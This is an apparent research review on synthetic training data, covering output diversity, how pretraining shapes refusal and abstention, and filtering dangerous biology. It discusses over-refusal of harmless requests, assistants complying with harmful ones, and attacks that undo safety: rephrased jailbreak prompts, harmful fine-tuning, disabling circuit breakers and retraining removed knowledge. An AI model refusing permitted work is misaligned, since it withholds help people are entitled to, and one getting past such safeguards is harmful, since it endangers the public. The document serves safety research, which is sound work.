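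Researchers measure variety of meaning with an embedding model, because word counts can't show when two texts make the same point in different words. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

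The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, converts the similarities between all pairs of texts into an effective number of different texts. Four unrelated stories score 4, and four copies of one story score 1. Two copies each of two unrelated stories score 2. Three copies of one story and a single unrelated one score about 1.75, because the odd one out adds less variety than an even split would. To calculate the score for $n$ texts, one puts the similarities in an $n \times n$ table, divides every entry by $n$ and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result:

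$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

In the last example, the eigenvalues are 3/4, 1/4 and two zeros, and the zeros don't affect the score. The score also reflects partial similarity. For example, two texts with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, which give a score of 1.38.

### Narrowing in the training text

Nguyen and colleagues counted the distinct word pairs in samples of web pages and of four kinds of rewritten text. The web pages had the most, whether the samples were matched by number of documents or by number of tokens. In the samples matched by tokens, REWIRE's rewrites had almost as many as the web pages and slightly more than Wikipedia-style paraphrases, extracted knowledge and question lists. They also plotted embeddings of 1,000 documents of each kind. Most of the Wikipedia-style paraphrases formed their own cluster, so a single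 prompt had made pages on many subjects resemble one another.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares human and synthetic text for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset). On a scale where 100 means no shared wording, human text scored 89.15 and synthetic text scored 79.60. The vocabulary of the human text also grew much faster as the sample got larger. The average distance in meaning between texts barely differed (0.9713 for human and 0.9507 for synthetic). Text from larger models was no more varied than text from small ones, possibly because instruction training makes the output of models of every size similar in style.

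The task also affects how varied a generator's output is. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) describes a set of synthetic answers that apply several techniques for reducing social bias. With one technique, 55% of the four-word sequences were distinct, but with another only 32% were.

Kang and colleagues compared single tokens and found a smaller difference. Common Crawl covered slightly more of the vocabulary than their synthetic sets, and its tokens were spread a little more evenly. Models trained on mixtures with rephrased text still had lower loss than the model trained on Common Crawl alone, so breadth of vocabulary alone does not determine loss.

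Some of the gaps in vocabulary were trivial. The token for a full stop followed by a blank line was rare in the Common Crawl text, and the model trained on that text had a high loss wherever the token appeared. Question lists had an excess of colons. No corpus in the study covered every token that was common in the test texts, which is one reason a mixture can outperform each of its parts. Counting single tokens can't detect a repeated sentence pattern, so this analysis may miss much of what a reader would call style.

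### Repeated templates

Niklaus and colleagues checked for templates directly. They took 10,000 mathematical word problems from each of six small generators and compared the first ten characters of each output. The last column below gives the average benchmark score of students trained on each generator's text, across all four of the researchers' own prompts:

| Generator | Distinct openings | Outputs with the commonest opening | Student score |
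|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 3,235 | 16.55 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 3,559 | 14.72 |
| Granite 3.1 | 1,627 | 1,152 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 2,481 | 14.79 |
| Falcon 3 | 476 | 3,733 | 15.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 40 | 7,619 | 14.49 |

Qwen 3 was the most repetitive generator. SmolLM2 was the most varied, but it was worse at following the prompt. In a smaller audit of 1,000 outputs from each model, all of Qwen 3's had separate problem and solution sections, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Qwen 3's outputs ranged from 100 to 2,600 tokens and SmolLM2's from 4 to 4,000. Niklaus and colleagues call Qwen 3's pattern "template collapse" and conclude that variety matters more than following the format.

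The other four generators don't fit this explanation well. Falcon 3 had only 476 distinct openings but produced the second-best students, while Gemma 3 had almost as many openings as SmolLM2 and produced the second-worst. The rank correlation between distinct openings and student score is about 0.49, which could easily arise by chance with six generators. Across more of their data, the researchers report a weak correlation (−0.29) between consistency of format and student score. SmolLM2's lead could instead come from its earlier training in rewriting.

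Ten characters is a very short opening, and the bold heading "Problem:" at the start of Qwen 3's printed example uses all ten. The smaller audit compared longer openings and found that 115 of Qwen 3's 1,000 outputs began with the same introductory text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. The difference is still large, but far fewer than three quarters of Qwen 3's problems began with the same sentence. SmolLM2's wide range of lengths is also a mixed sign, because a four-token output is a failed one.

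### From the corpus to the student

In early experiments, models' writing narrowed when they were trained repeatedly on model output. Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, fine-tuned models over several rounds, each time on text from the previous round's model. The variety of words, sentence structures and meanings fell from round to round, most of all in creative tasks. Developers rarely train models this way. They mix in natural text and usually generate the synthetic text with a different model.

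The large pretraining studies of 2025 and 2026, such as those by Kang and colleagues and Niklaus and colleagues, could have tested whether a single round has a similar effect, but they measured loss or benchmark scores instead of the trained models' writing. A direct test would train one base model on natural text and another on a mixture of natural and synthetic text, have both continue the same openings many times, and compare how varied the continuations are.

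Without that test, the training objective gives some idea of what to expect. The weighted blend that minimises the loss is not an average of styles, because the model continues each prompt in the style of the sources where that prompt is most likely to appear. If source $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the corpus and contains the prompt $c$ with probability $p_i(c)$, its weight in the continuation is

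$$w_i(c) = \frac{w_i\,p_i(c)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(c)}$$

Suppose 40% of a corpus is synthetic, and a neatly worded question is 20 times more likely to appear in the synthetic part than in the natural part. An ideal predictor trained on that corpus would give the synthetic style 93% of the weight when answering the question. If the prompt were instead the opening of a rambling forum post, 20 times more likely in the natural part, the synthetic style would get 3%. Real models only approximate this, but it suggests that synthetic text mostly affects how a model answers questions and explains things, and leaves its ability to imitate a diary or an argument largely intact. Most users of an assistant ask questions, so they would see the narrower style more often than the synthetic share of the corpus suggests.

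Fine-tuning experiments offer some indirect evidence. *Debias It Yourself* compares a model's output on 50 prompts before and after training on the paper's synthetic answers. After training, 7.02% of the five-word sequences in the model's output also appeared in the training answers, up from 5.30% before. No output was a near copy of a training answer. Training therefore transferred little exact wording in this case, but the test was small and could not detect a shared tone or structure.

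### Assistant phrasing and mistaken identity

Stock phrases from assistants get into pretraining text. Niklaus and colleagues print sample documents from their released dataset, including an FAQ about heart monitors that contains the line "Here's the FAQ:" and ends with a paragraph praising its own answers. Another sample should be a table, but it only describes one and then offers a question with the words "One question could be". A model trained on billions of tokens of such text will assign these phrases some probability before any post-training.

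The SYNTH models are an extreme case because they reply like assistants without any post-training. Most base models train on a mixture of synthetic and web text, so they probably reply like assistants to some prompts and continue others as ordinary web text.

A model can misidentify itself in the same way. A base model has no separate record of who made it, so when a prompt asks for its name, it continues with whatever name usually follows in similar training text. Since 2023, that name has often been ChatGPT. In December 2023, xAI's model Grok refused a request and cited OpenAI's policies, which an xAI engineer blamed on ChatGPT output that the company had accidentally collected from the web. A year later, users found that DeepSeek-V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT.

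When a model gives the wrong name for itself, it shows that some of its training text came from or described another company's model. The wrong name doesn't show whether the developer collected that text by accident or generated it on purpose, or whether it entered in pretraining or post-training. It is also a poor measure of inherited style, because a few post-training examples can probably correct the name without changing how the model writes. Developers can also supply the right name during pretraining. *It's All Training* lists documentation about the model itself among the source documents for SYNTH.

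### Sameness across companies

Different companies' assistants also give similar answers to one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected answers to open-ended prompts from more than 70 models. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time, and the paper describes two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Individual models also gave similar answers when sampled repeatedly on the same prompt. The average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different prompts.

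Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this comparison exaggerates the sameness, because any two sensible answers to one prompt share a topic, a format and some vocabulary. They used a language model to sort 100 answers to each of 15 prompts by their central idea and compared answers with different ideas. Of these pairs, 20% had a similarity above 0.8, or 32% with a second method of grouping the answers. In the original paper, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, the figure for all pairs was 61%. The models' answers are therefore more alike than the shared prompt alone would make them, but by a factor of two or three, which is far less than the original comparison suggests.

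Schaeffer and colleagues did not find the two clusters of metaphors for time either. When they labelled 2,150 of the original answers, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers used the river. Among the answers that used only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. They calculated this much like a Vendi score, but from the share of each metaphor. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

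Neither paper has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of human writers might also choose that comparison often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing but suspected that models had written most of them, so they did not use them.

The comparison between companies can't show which cause makes their models' answers similar. Developers train on much of the same web text, use some of the same synthetic datasets and post-train their models in similar ways, and any of these would make the answers more alike.

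### How much post-training contributes

Comparing a base model with later versions of the same model gives a clearer answer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) makes this comparison for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developer has released a copy from every training stage. The researchers sampled 16 outputs for each prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing. On average, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished models.

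Olmo 3 has a Think version, which writes out its reasoning, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both go through fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training (which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones), and then reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

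| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety. Removing the written reasoning from the Think model's replies restored none of the lost variety, so the reasoning format didn't cause the loss.

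The Think model wrote much the same story in different words. In story writing, its score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Rephrased corpora have nearly the opposite pattern, with less varied wording but almost as much variety of meaning, because each source document supplies its own content.

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, which differ from one another more than right ones do. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and the Think model 93%. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct answers, about 60% of the narrowing remained in mathematics and less than 10% on one of the programming tests. Story writing has no correct answer to converge on, but an automated judge preferred the post-trained models' stories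 to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

These results make post-training the best-supported cause of sameness in finished assistants. They don't rule out a contribution from pretraining, because all the Olmo 3 models share one base model, and comparing them would not show whether synthetic text had already narrowed it. But the base model gives 3.4 effectively different outputs where the finished one gives 1.8, so a good deal of variety remains after pretraining.

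The results also implicate synthetic text, but in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The Think model was fine-tuned on 2.3 million reasoning texts from two other models, and this caused the largest single drop. That stage used only synthetic text, whereas pretraining usually mixes it with natural text. Post-training and synthetic text also reinforce each other, because the models that generate pretraining data are themselves post-trained.

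### Remedies

Rewording the prompt is easy and has a measurable effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new phrasings of their metaphor request, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. All five made the answers more varied by most of their embedding measures. Under the most effective phrasings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas only rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Better prompts seem to make a model repeat its most common answer less often without producing many new ones.

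*It's All Training* reports that PleIAs found rotating instructions wasn't enough for a whole corpus, because a single large model still kept using a few phrasings and formats. The company then trained a smaller model to write queries under constraints, such as difficulty and imagined user, that a program picks at random for each query. This forces variety in the attributes the developer chose, but doesn't add it in others. The paper doesn't compare the variety of the queries before and after the change, or the variety of the student models' writing, so the evidence for this remedy is mostly PleIAs's own experience.

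Using several generators has somewhat better support. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 starts from the already narrowed Think model and trains on answers from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues advise against relying on one or two generators. The two datasets also differ in other ways, such as the removal of reasoning text, so the number of generators may not fully explain the gain. Adding generators also helps less if their answers are similar. When Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to a prompt, about 8 of the 25 models had contributed to them. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that about 22 would have contributed if the models were interchangeable, so the models are distinct enough for a mixture to add some variety.

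There is less evidence that changing how a model samples its words makes its output more varied. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which drops every token whose probability is too far below that of the most likely one, but most of the sameness remained. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in variety, so Jiang's result is weak evidence about other sampling methods.

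Natural text adds variety without the need to specify it in a prompt. Web pages have more varied word pairs than any of the rewrites that Nguyen and colleagues tested, and mixing web pages into the training data also recovers some of the performance lost on benchmarks about everyday situations. According to the weighting formula above, mixing in natural text should also preserve a base model's ability to write in styles that the generator never uses, though the mixing experiments did not test this.

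These changes to the pretraining corpus will do little for users if post-training then removes the variety. Skipping the example answers and preference training preserves the variety but leaves the model much weaker. The Olmo 3 models that went straight to reinforcement learning solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems, and the automated judge rated their stories no better than the base model's.

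## How does pretraining data affect whether a model refuses?

Many base models refuse some harmful requests even though nobody trained them to. Developers can strengthen this tendency by adding refusals and rewritten harmful text to the pretraining corpus. For plainly harmful requests, though, post-training mostly determines whether a finished assistant refuses. The effect of pretraining is easier to see after further fine-tuning.

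### Three kinds of declining

In a safety refusal, a model declines a harmful request, such as a request for help with fraud. In an over-refusal, it declines a harmless one, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, perhaps because the question contains the word "kill". In an abstention, it declines because it does not know the answer. The reply "I can't help with that" could be any of these, so researchers distinguish them by the questions they ask.

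Researchers measure safety refusal by sending a model harmful requests from a set such as JailbreakBench or HarmBench. They either search the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or ask another model whether each reply gives harmful help. The share of requests that get such help is called the attack success rate, even when the "attack" is only a direct question. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods because small models sometimes ramble, or apologise and then help anyway. A model that refused 40 requests out of 100, helped with 35 and rambled in the other 25 would have a refusal rate of 40% and an attack success rate of 35%.

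Tests of over-refusal use harmless requests. Some are everyday requests, while others, such as those in XSTest and PHTest, look dangerous, so a cautious model is more likely to refuse them. A judge model can sort the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. Both partial and full refusals count as over-refusal.

Researchers test abstention by asking questions that are obscure or have no answer. A high abstention rate alone proves little, since a model can decline and answer in the same reply. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports this problem in models that answer questions about images. Two post-training methods raised refusal of unanswerable questions to between 84% and 95% in one condition, but some of those replies also gave an answer. None of the models refused any of 176 harmless requests to describe an image.

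### Refusals in base models

In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and searched the replies for common refusal phrases. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

ChatGPT's replies cannot be the only source of this behaviour. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, although Meta trained it on web pages collected before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Pythia 12B, whose training corpus dates from 2020, refused 13%. Natural text, including forum threads, advice columns and novels, also contains refusals that a base model can imitate.

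Assistant conversations on the web probably changed how later models refuse. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while many from Qwen and Gemma read like a chatbot's. Grok's refusal citing OpenAI's policies, described in the previous section, is a clearer case of copied assistant text. But developers may also have added such text themselves. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, lists model-written text and instruction data among the model's pretraining sources, so these "base" models did not necessarily train only on web text.

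The prompt also has a large effect on refusals. Kissane's team had formatted each request as a user's message followed by a space for an assistant's reply. When they added an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100%, although many of its replies were claims of confusion or inability. The weighting formula in the previous section predicts such a shift, because the introduction makes the text more like documents in which assistants speak.

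*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect from the first words of the reply. Different openings made a base model refuse or comply in different ways, and these patterns corresponded to different types of training data. The most direct evidence that training data causes such links comes from mathematics. In the mid-training data for Olmo 3 7B, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that data and trained the model again. When they made replies to mathematics problems start with "Chicken", accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. A stock refusal opening in synthetic text could plausibly become a cue in the same way.

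Refusal rates vary between base models, and some hardly refuse at all. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that an OLMo base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, while all four of its post-trained versions refused nearly all of them.

Researchers disagree about whether chat training strengthens the refusals a base model already makes or replaces them with something new. Kissane and colleagues compared the models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that tracks refusal. In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's direction to the base model's activations produced more refusals, and removing it nearly eliminated them. They concluded that chat training had reinforced an existing mechanism. In LLaMA 1, removing the direction made little difference.

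*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested the reverse transfer, applying directions from base models to post-trained ones, on the same Qwen and Gemma models and on Llama 3.1 8B. The directions had only a limited effect. Chat training probably builds on what the base model learned about refusing but also changes it a good deal.

### Refusals from the generator

Rephrasing pipelines can add refusals to the pretraining data. The model that rephrases the documents is usually a post-trained assistant, and when a document describes a crime or contains abuse, the model may reply that it cannot help with the text instead of rewriting it. Unless the developer removes that reply, it enters the corpus in place of the rewritten page.

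Even a low refusal rate can put many refusals in a large synthetic corpus. Suppose a generator writes 1.35 billion samples and refuses 0.1% of the time, which could happen if one source page in a hundred were offensive and the generator refused a tenth of those. The corpus would then contain 1.35 million refusals. At 40 tokens each, they would total 54 million tokens, a negligible share of a modern corpus, but they would all cluster around the same few subjects.

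What the student learns from the generator's refusals depends on the text around them. If the pipeline keeps only the generator's output, each refusal is a short document with no request before it. The student learns that such sentences exist, but not what triggers them. Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer data includes the source segment before the generated text. A refusal there would directly follow the offensive passage, so the student could learn the connection.

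Developers screen out these samples with fairly simple methods, such as searching for stock phrases, as Kissane's team did to count refusals, or dropping very short outputs. The 50-token minimum that Su and colleagues used for Nemotron-CC would catch many one-line refusals. NVIDIA's engineers later removed samples in which a generator refused to translate. A filter that caught 95% of the refusals in the hypothetical corpus would still leave 67,500. A broad phrase search also deletes harmless pages, such as a short story in which someone says "I'm sorry, I can't".

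Phrase searches also miss passages where the generator softened the text, left out the offensive part or added a warning. These changes may affect a student model more than outright refusals do, because they alter how the corpus covers a subject and are harder to find. No study cited here compares matching models trained with and without leaked refusals, so the size of the effect on students is unknown.

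### Putting refusals in on purpose

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) set out to produce these accidental effects deliberately. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of educational web pages, mathematics, code and Cosmopedia's textbooks, and changed how they handled harmful material in the corpus.

The researchers first scored the web text for harm. An OpenAI model rated sample pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used its ratings to train a small classifier. They also had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model score pages with the same instructions. Each page received the higher of the classifier's and Qwen's scores, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

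An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the pages with scores of 1 to 3. It had to keep the facts, explain why the subject was sensitive and make every sentence safe to read by itself. The rewriting used twelve prompts, with formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, and produced about 100 billion tokens.

One of their examples starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewrite is a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynching was a painful part of American history, connected to racism. The opening of the conversation omits the city and the year, and it describes the victims hanging from trees. The original caption doesn't mention trees, and the mob used a lamp post. The rewrite adds moral context that the page lacked, but it is a worse record of the event.

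A generator turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, each with a harmful request based on the page and a polite reply that declined it, gave a reason and sometimes offered an alternative. The researchers replaced the speaker labels with names and occupations so that the student model would not associate refusal with one chat format. Llama then rewrote the dialogues as articles with a moral lesson, because people also learn ethics from ordinary reading.

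Finally, the researchers inserted a special marker into harmful passages, at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length. They never put it in safe text, so a model trained on the corpus gives the marker a high probability when a passage turns harmful. As the model writes, their decoding method, SafeBeam, keeps several candidate continuations, discards the half in which the marker is most likely to come next, and chooses among the rest by ordinary probability.

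### What Safety Pretraining achieved

Base models do not reliably follow chat requests, so Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as the openings of texts for the models to continue. These attacks succeeded 44% of the time against a model trained on ordinary data and 11% of the time against one trained with their method.

Post-training then removed most of the difference. The researchers trained all the models on ordinary conversations and safety examples, after which they describe every model's attack success rate as near zero. Next they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with nothing harmful in it. This alone weakened the safety training, and the models' rates moved apart again:

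| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Those pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral-education articles added | 20.0% |
| Harm markers added | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but their own figures do not support that. The rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points compared with using only the safest pages, the refusal dialogues lowered it by a further 8.5, and the moral education articles by a further 5.1. (The next section covers the poor result of filtering alone.) However, the parts were added in a fixed order, so the later ones had less left to improve, and moral education might have done more if it had come first.

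The markers produced the biggest drop, but they change how the model writes as well as what it learns. Li and colleagues note that the markers work much less well without SafeBeam. Adding them only during post-training left the rate at about 30%, so including them throughout pretraining seems to matter.

The loss in helpfulness is less clear. Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless but suspicious-looking requests from PHTest, and scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. Yet they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in the paper's introduction. Both could be true if the loss is small, since 300 requests are too few to detect a change of a percentage point or two.

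Li and colleagues tested the released model, SafeLM, under harsher conditions. It did well on direct harmful requests, but so did an ordinary model with standard safety post-training. Although SafeLM's protection had survived training on mathematics, both models had attack success rates above 75% after being fine-tuned on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. SafeBeam reduced SafeLM's rate only to somewhat over 60%.

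Li and colleagues also question whether rewriting is enough in principle. They built an artificial world of invented drugs and outcomes, in which the only harmful requests ask how to cause a bad outcome. After harmless fine-tuning, a model trained on rewritten versions of the harmful text complied with 62% of these requests, compared with 43% for a model trained without that text. Maini and colleagues found the opposite, with less compliance after rewriting the text than after leaving it out. This may be because the rewrites in the artificial world used templates that called the outcome dangerous, which teach much less than a classroom discussion would. But any rewrite that keeps the facts also keeps some of the information needed for a harmful answer.

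Their own method adds a verdict of safe or unsafe after every passage of up to about 100 words, in both pretraining and post-training. Models trained on the verdicts in both stages retained this behaviour through harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on them only in post-training. This is a better-controlled test of whether the effects of early training last, because the two groups learned the same behaviour and differed mainly in when they learned it.

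Even so, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning stayed at 7% only when the developer mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data and adjusted the prompt. Without those two controls, it rose to 79.5%, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave them out.

### When in pretraining to begin

Maini and colleagues used their altered corpus from the first step of training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a later start works better. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with a total budget of 600 billion tokens. Each model trained on safe text alone until they added the rewritten pages, refusals and markers, which they did after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or not at all.

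The best time to start depended on the decoding method. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest base models and the safest assistants. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the marker means.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once it has a grasp of language and general facts, and that lessons introduced too early may become shallow rules. They did not test this explanation. They found that introducing the lessons early made safe and harmful text easier to distinguish using the models' activations, but this clearer internal distinction did not always lead to safer replies under ordinary sampling.

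An early start had no visible cost in ability:

| Safety measures begin after | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% |

The model trained only on safe text answered half as many trivia questions as the one trained with rewritten pages from the start. Rewriting may have preserved facts that the safe-only corpus lacked. But the model that received rewritten pages for the last 40% of training gained nothing on TriviaQA, which does not fit that explanation well.

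Starting early also made models slightly more likely to comply with everyday harmless requests under ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam, it made them refuse harmless requests slightly more often, but the answers they did give were more often helpful.

The schedules also differ in quantity, since a model that starts at 0% sees far more refusals than one that starts at 60%. Sam and colleagues reply that more of this data did not consistently make a model safer, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. That is reasonable, but a moderate amount might simply work better than a large one, regardless of timing. Giving every model the same number of refusals on different schedules would separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

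### Teaching a model to say it does not know

SYNTH, the Wikipedia-based corpus from PleIAs, is deliberately designed to teach abstention. Its generator answers each query with the source passage in context. If every query had a good answer in its passage, the corpus would contain no unanswered questions, and a model trained on it would learn to answer everything.

PleIAs therefore designed 20% of these queries to call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. According to *It's All Training*, the generator's settings make 10% of the queries "negative", 5% "absurd" and 5% "ambiguous". Invented questions about the ferry from the opening section illustrate what these labels might mean. A negative query might ask who built the ferry, which the page does not say, so the model should abstain. An absurd query might ask which airline bought the ferry in 1968, a false premise that the answer should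 correct. An ambiguous query might ask "How much did it cost?", which could refer to a ticket or to the boat, so a good answer would cover both or ask which one the user means.

These examples teach a model about the limits of its information, not how to turn down harmful requests, though the paper calls both "refusal". PleIAs had to build them into the corpus because its models get no post-training and see no ordinary web text. According to the paper, developers who leave out web data must engineer many behaviours, including refusal, that a model might otherwise pick up from natural text. Kissane and colleagues' tests of base models give this claim some support.

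The SYNTH models abstain more on subjects outside their sources, but the paper does not compare them with a model trained without the 20%. The reasoning passages may also contribute, because the score on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, fell by 9.1 points when PleIAs removed them.

Polite abstentions also caused measurement errors, because the program that split replies into factual claims sometimes took an apologetic opening literally and extracted claims such as "the speaker is afraid". About 6% of all extracted claims were of this kind.

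### How far post-training overrides pretraining

A short post-training run can change both refusal and abstention. Phi-4, for example, began to abstain on most SimpleQA questions only after post-training. In the safety experiments by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, models with very different pretraining data all refused nearly every direct harmful request after training on safety examples.

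*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the released assistant Mistral 7B Instruct complied with about 70% of a set of harmful requests, and that refusal varied widely among other released assistants. Their developers have not published the full training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. It does show that general training in following instructions does not guarantee refusal.

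Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a 111-billion-parameter business model, describes removing known sources of sexual and child-abuse material from the pretraining data. Cohere did most of the work on refusal after pretraining, using examples where the model should refuse and examples where it should help. The examples where it should help included factual questions about sensitive subjects and harmless requests worded like harmful ones, so that the model could not rely on alarming words to decide when to refuse.

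Fine-tuning on example answers made Cohere's model safer more efficiently than preference training did, but preference training was crucial for limiting over-refusal. Cohere also trained the model to apply stricter or looser rules depending on instructions at the start of a conversation. In the strict mode it avoids sensitive subjects altogether, while in the looser mode it can discuss them factually. Both modes use the same parameters and pretraining data.

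Over-refusal in a finished assistant is weak evidence about its pretraining. To find out whether pretraining caused the refusals that users complained about in gpt-oss, a researcher would need its base model, which OpenAI has not released.

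## Does removing harmful text make a model safer?

Removing harmful text can keep a model from learning specific dangerous knowledge. It does much less to make a model refuse to write abuse or help with fraud, and in some experiments it made such behaviour harder to correct afterwards.

A model can't explain how to make a virus spread through the air unless it has learned some precise facts, and few documents contain them. Writing an insult requires no special facts, so a model that has learned ordinary English, including ordinary arguments, can already do it. Filtering insults out of the training data may make the model less likely to write them, but it will still be able to.

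### Keeping dangerous biology out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test of removing knowledge. They compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained with and without documents on biology that could help someone build a weapon. The training data consisted of 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data.

Their filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a Llama model extracted from about 15,000 research papers on such biology. The strong version deletes every document that contains two or more of the terms, including 8.4% of the web documents. The weak version treats web text the same way, but passes flagged mid-training documents to a small classifier, which kept about half of them. Even the version that used the most computation of those the team tried, with the classifier checking both kinds of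 data, added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that test fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

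| Filter | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were scored separately. On multiple choice they kept at least half of their lead over guessing, possibly because they had learned general tricks for such questions. Filtering did not meaningfully lower scores on the general tests. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering helps.

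The unfiltered model had little knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, so the result may not hold for a model that can infer a missing fact.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads an open model can try to train the missing knowledge back in. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with 305 million tokens of the relevant papers over 10,000 training steps, and the filtered models still resisted relearning it. The team estimates that they withstood more than ten times as much training as models with existing post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

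This resistance is large compared with the alternatives but small in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and the researchers concede that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. But the papers in the biology set came from PubMed, a public database, so an attacker who wants published knowledge mainly has to select the right papers.

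*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also disputes that missing information is the only reason these models relearn slowly.

Filtering gives no protection when the information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When given the abstract, filtered and unfiltered models both answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when a model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with the question. This is a serious weakness for models that search the web as they work. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the paper without the model, though that person might not understand it.

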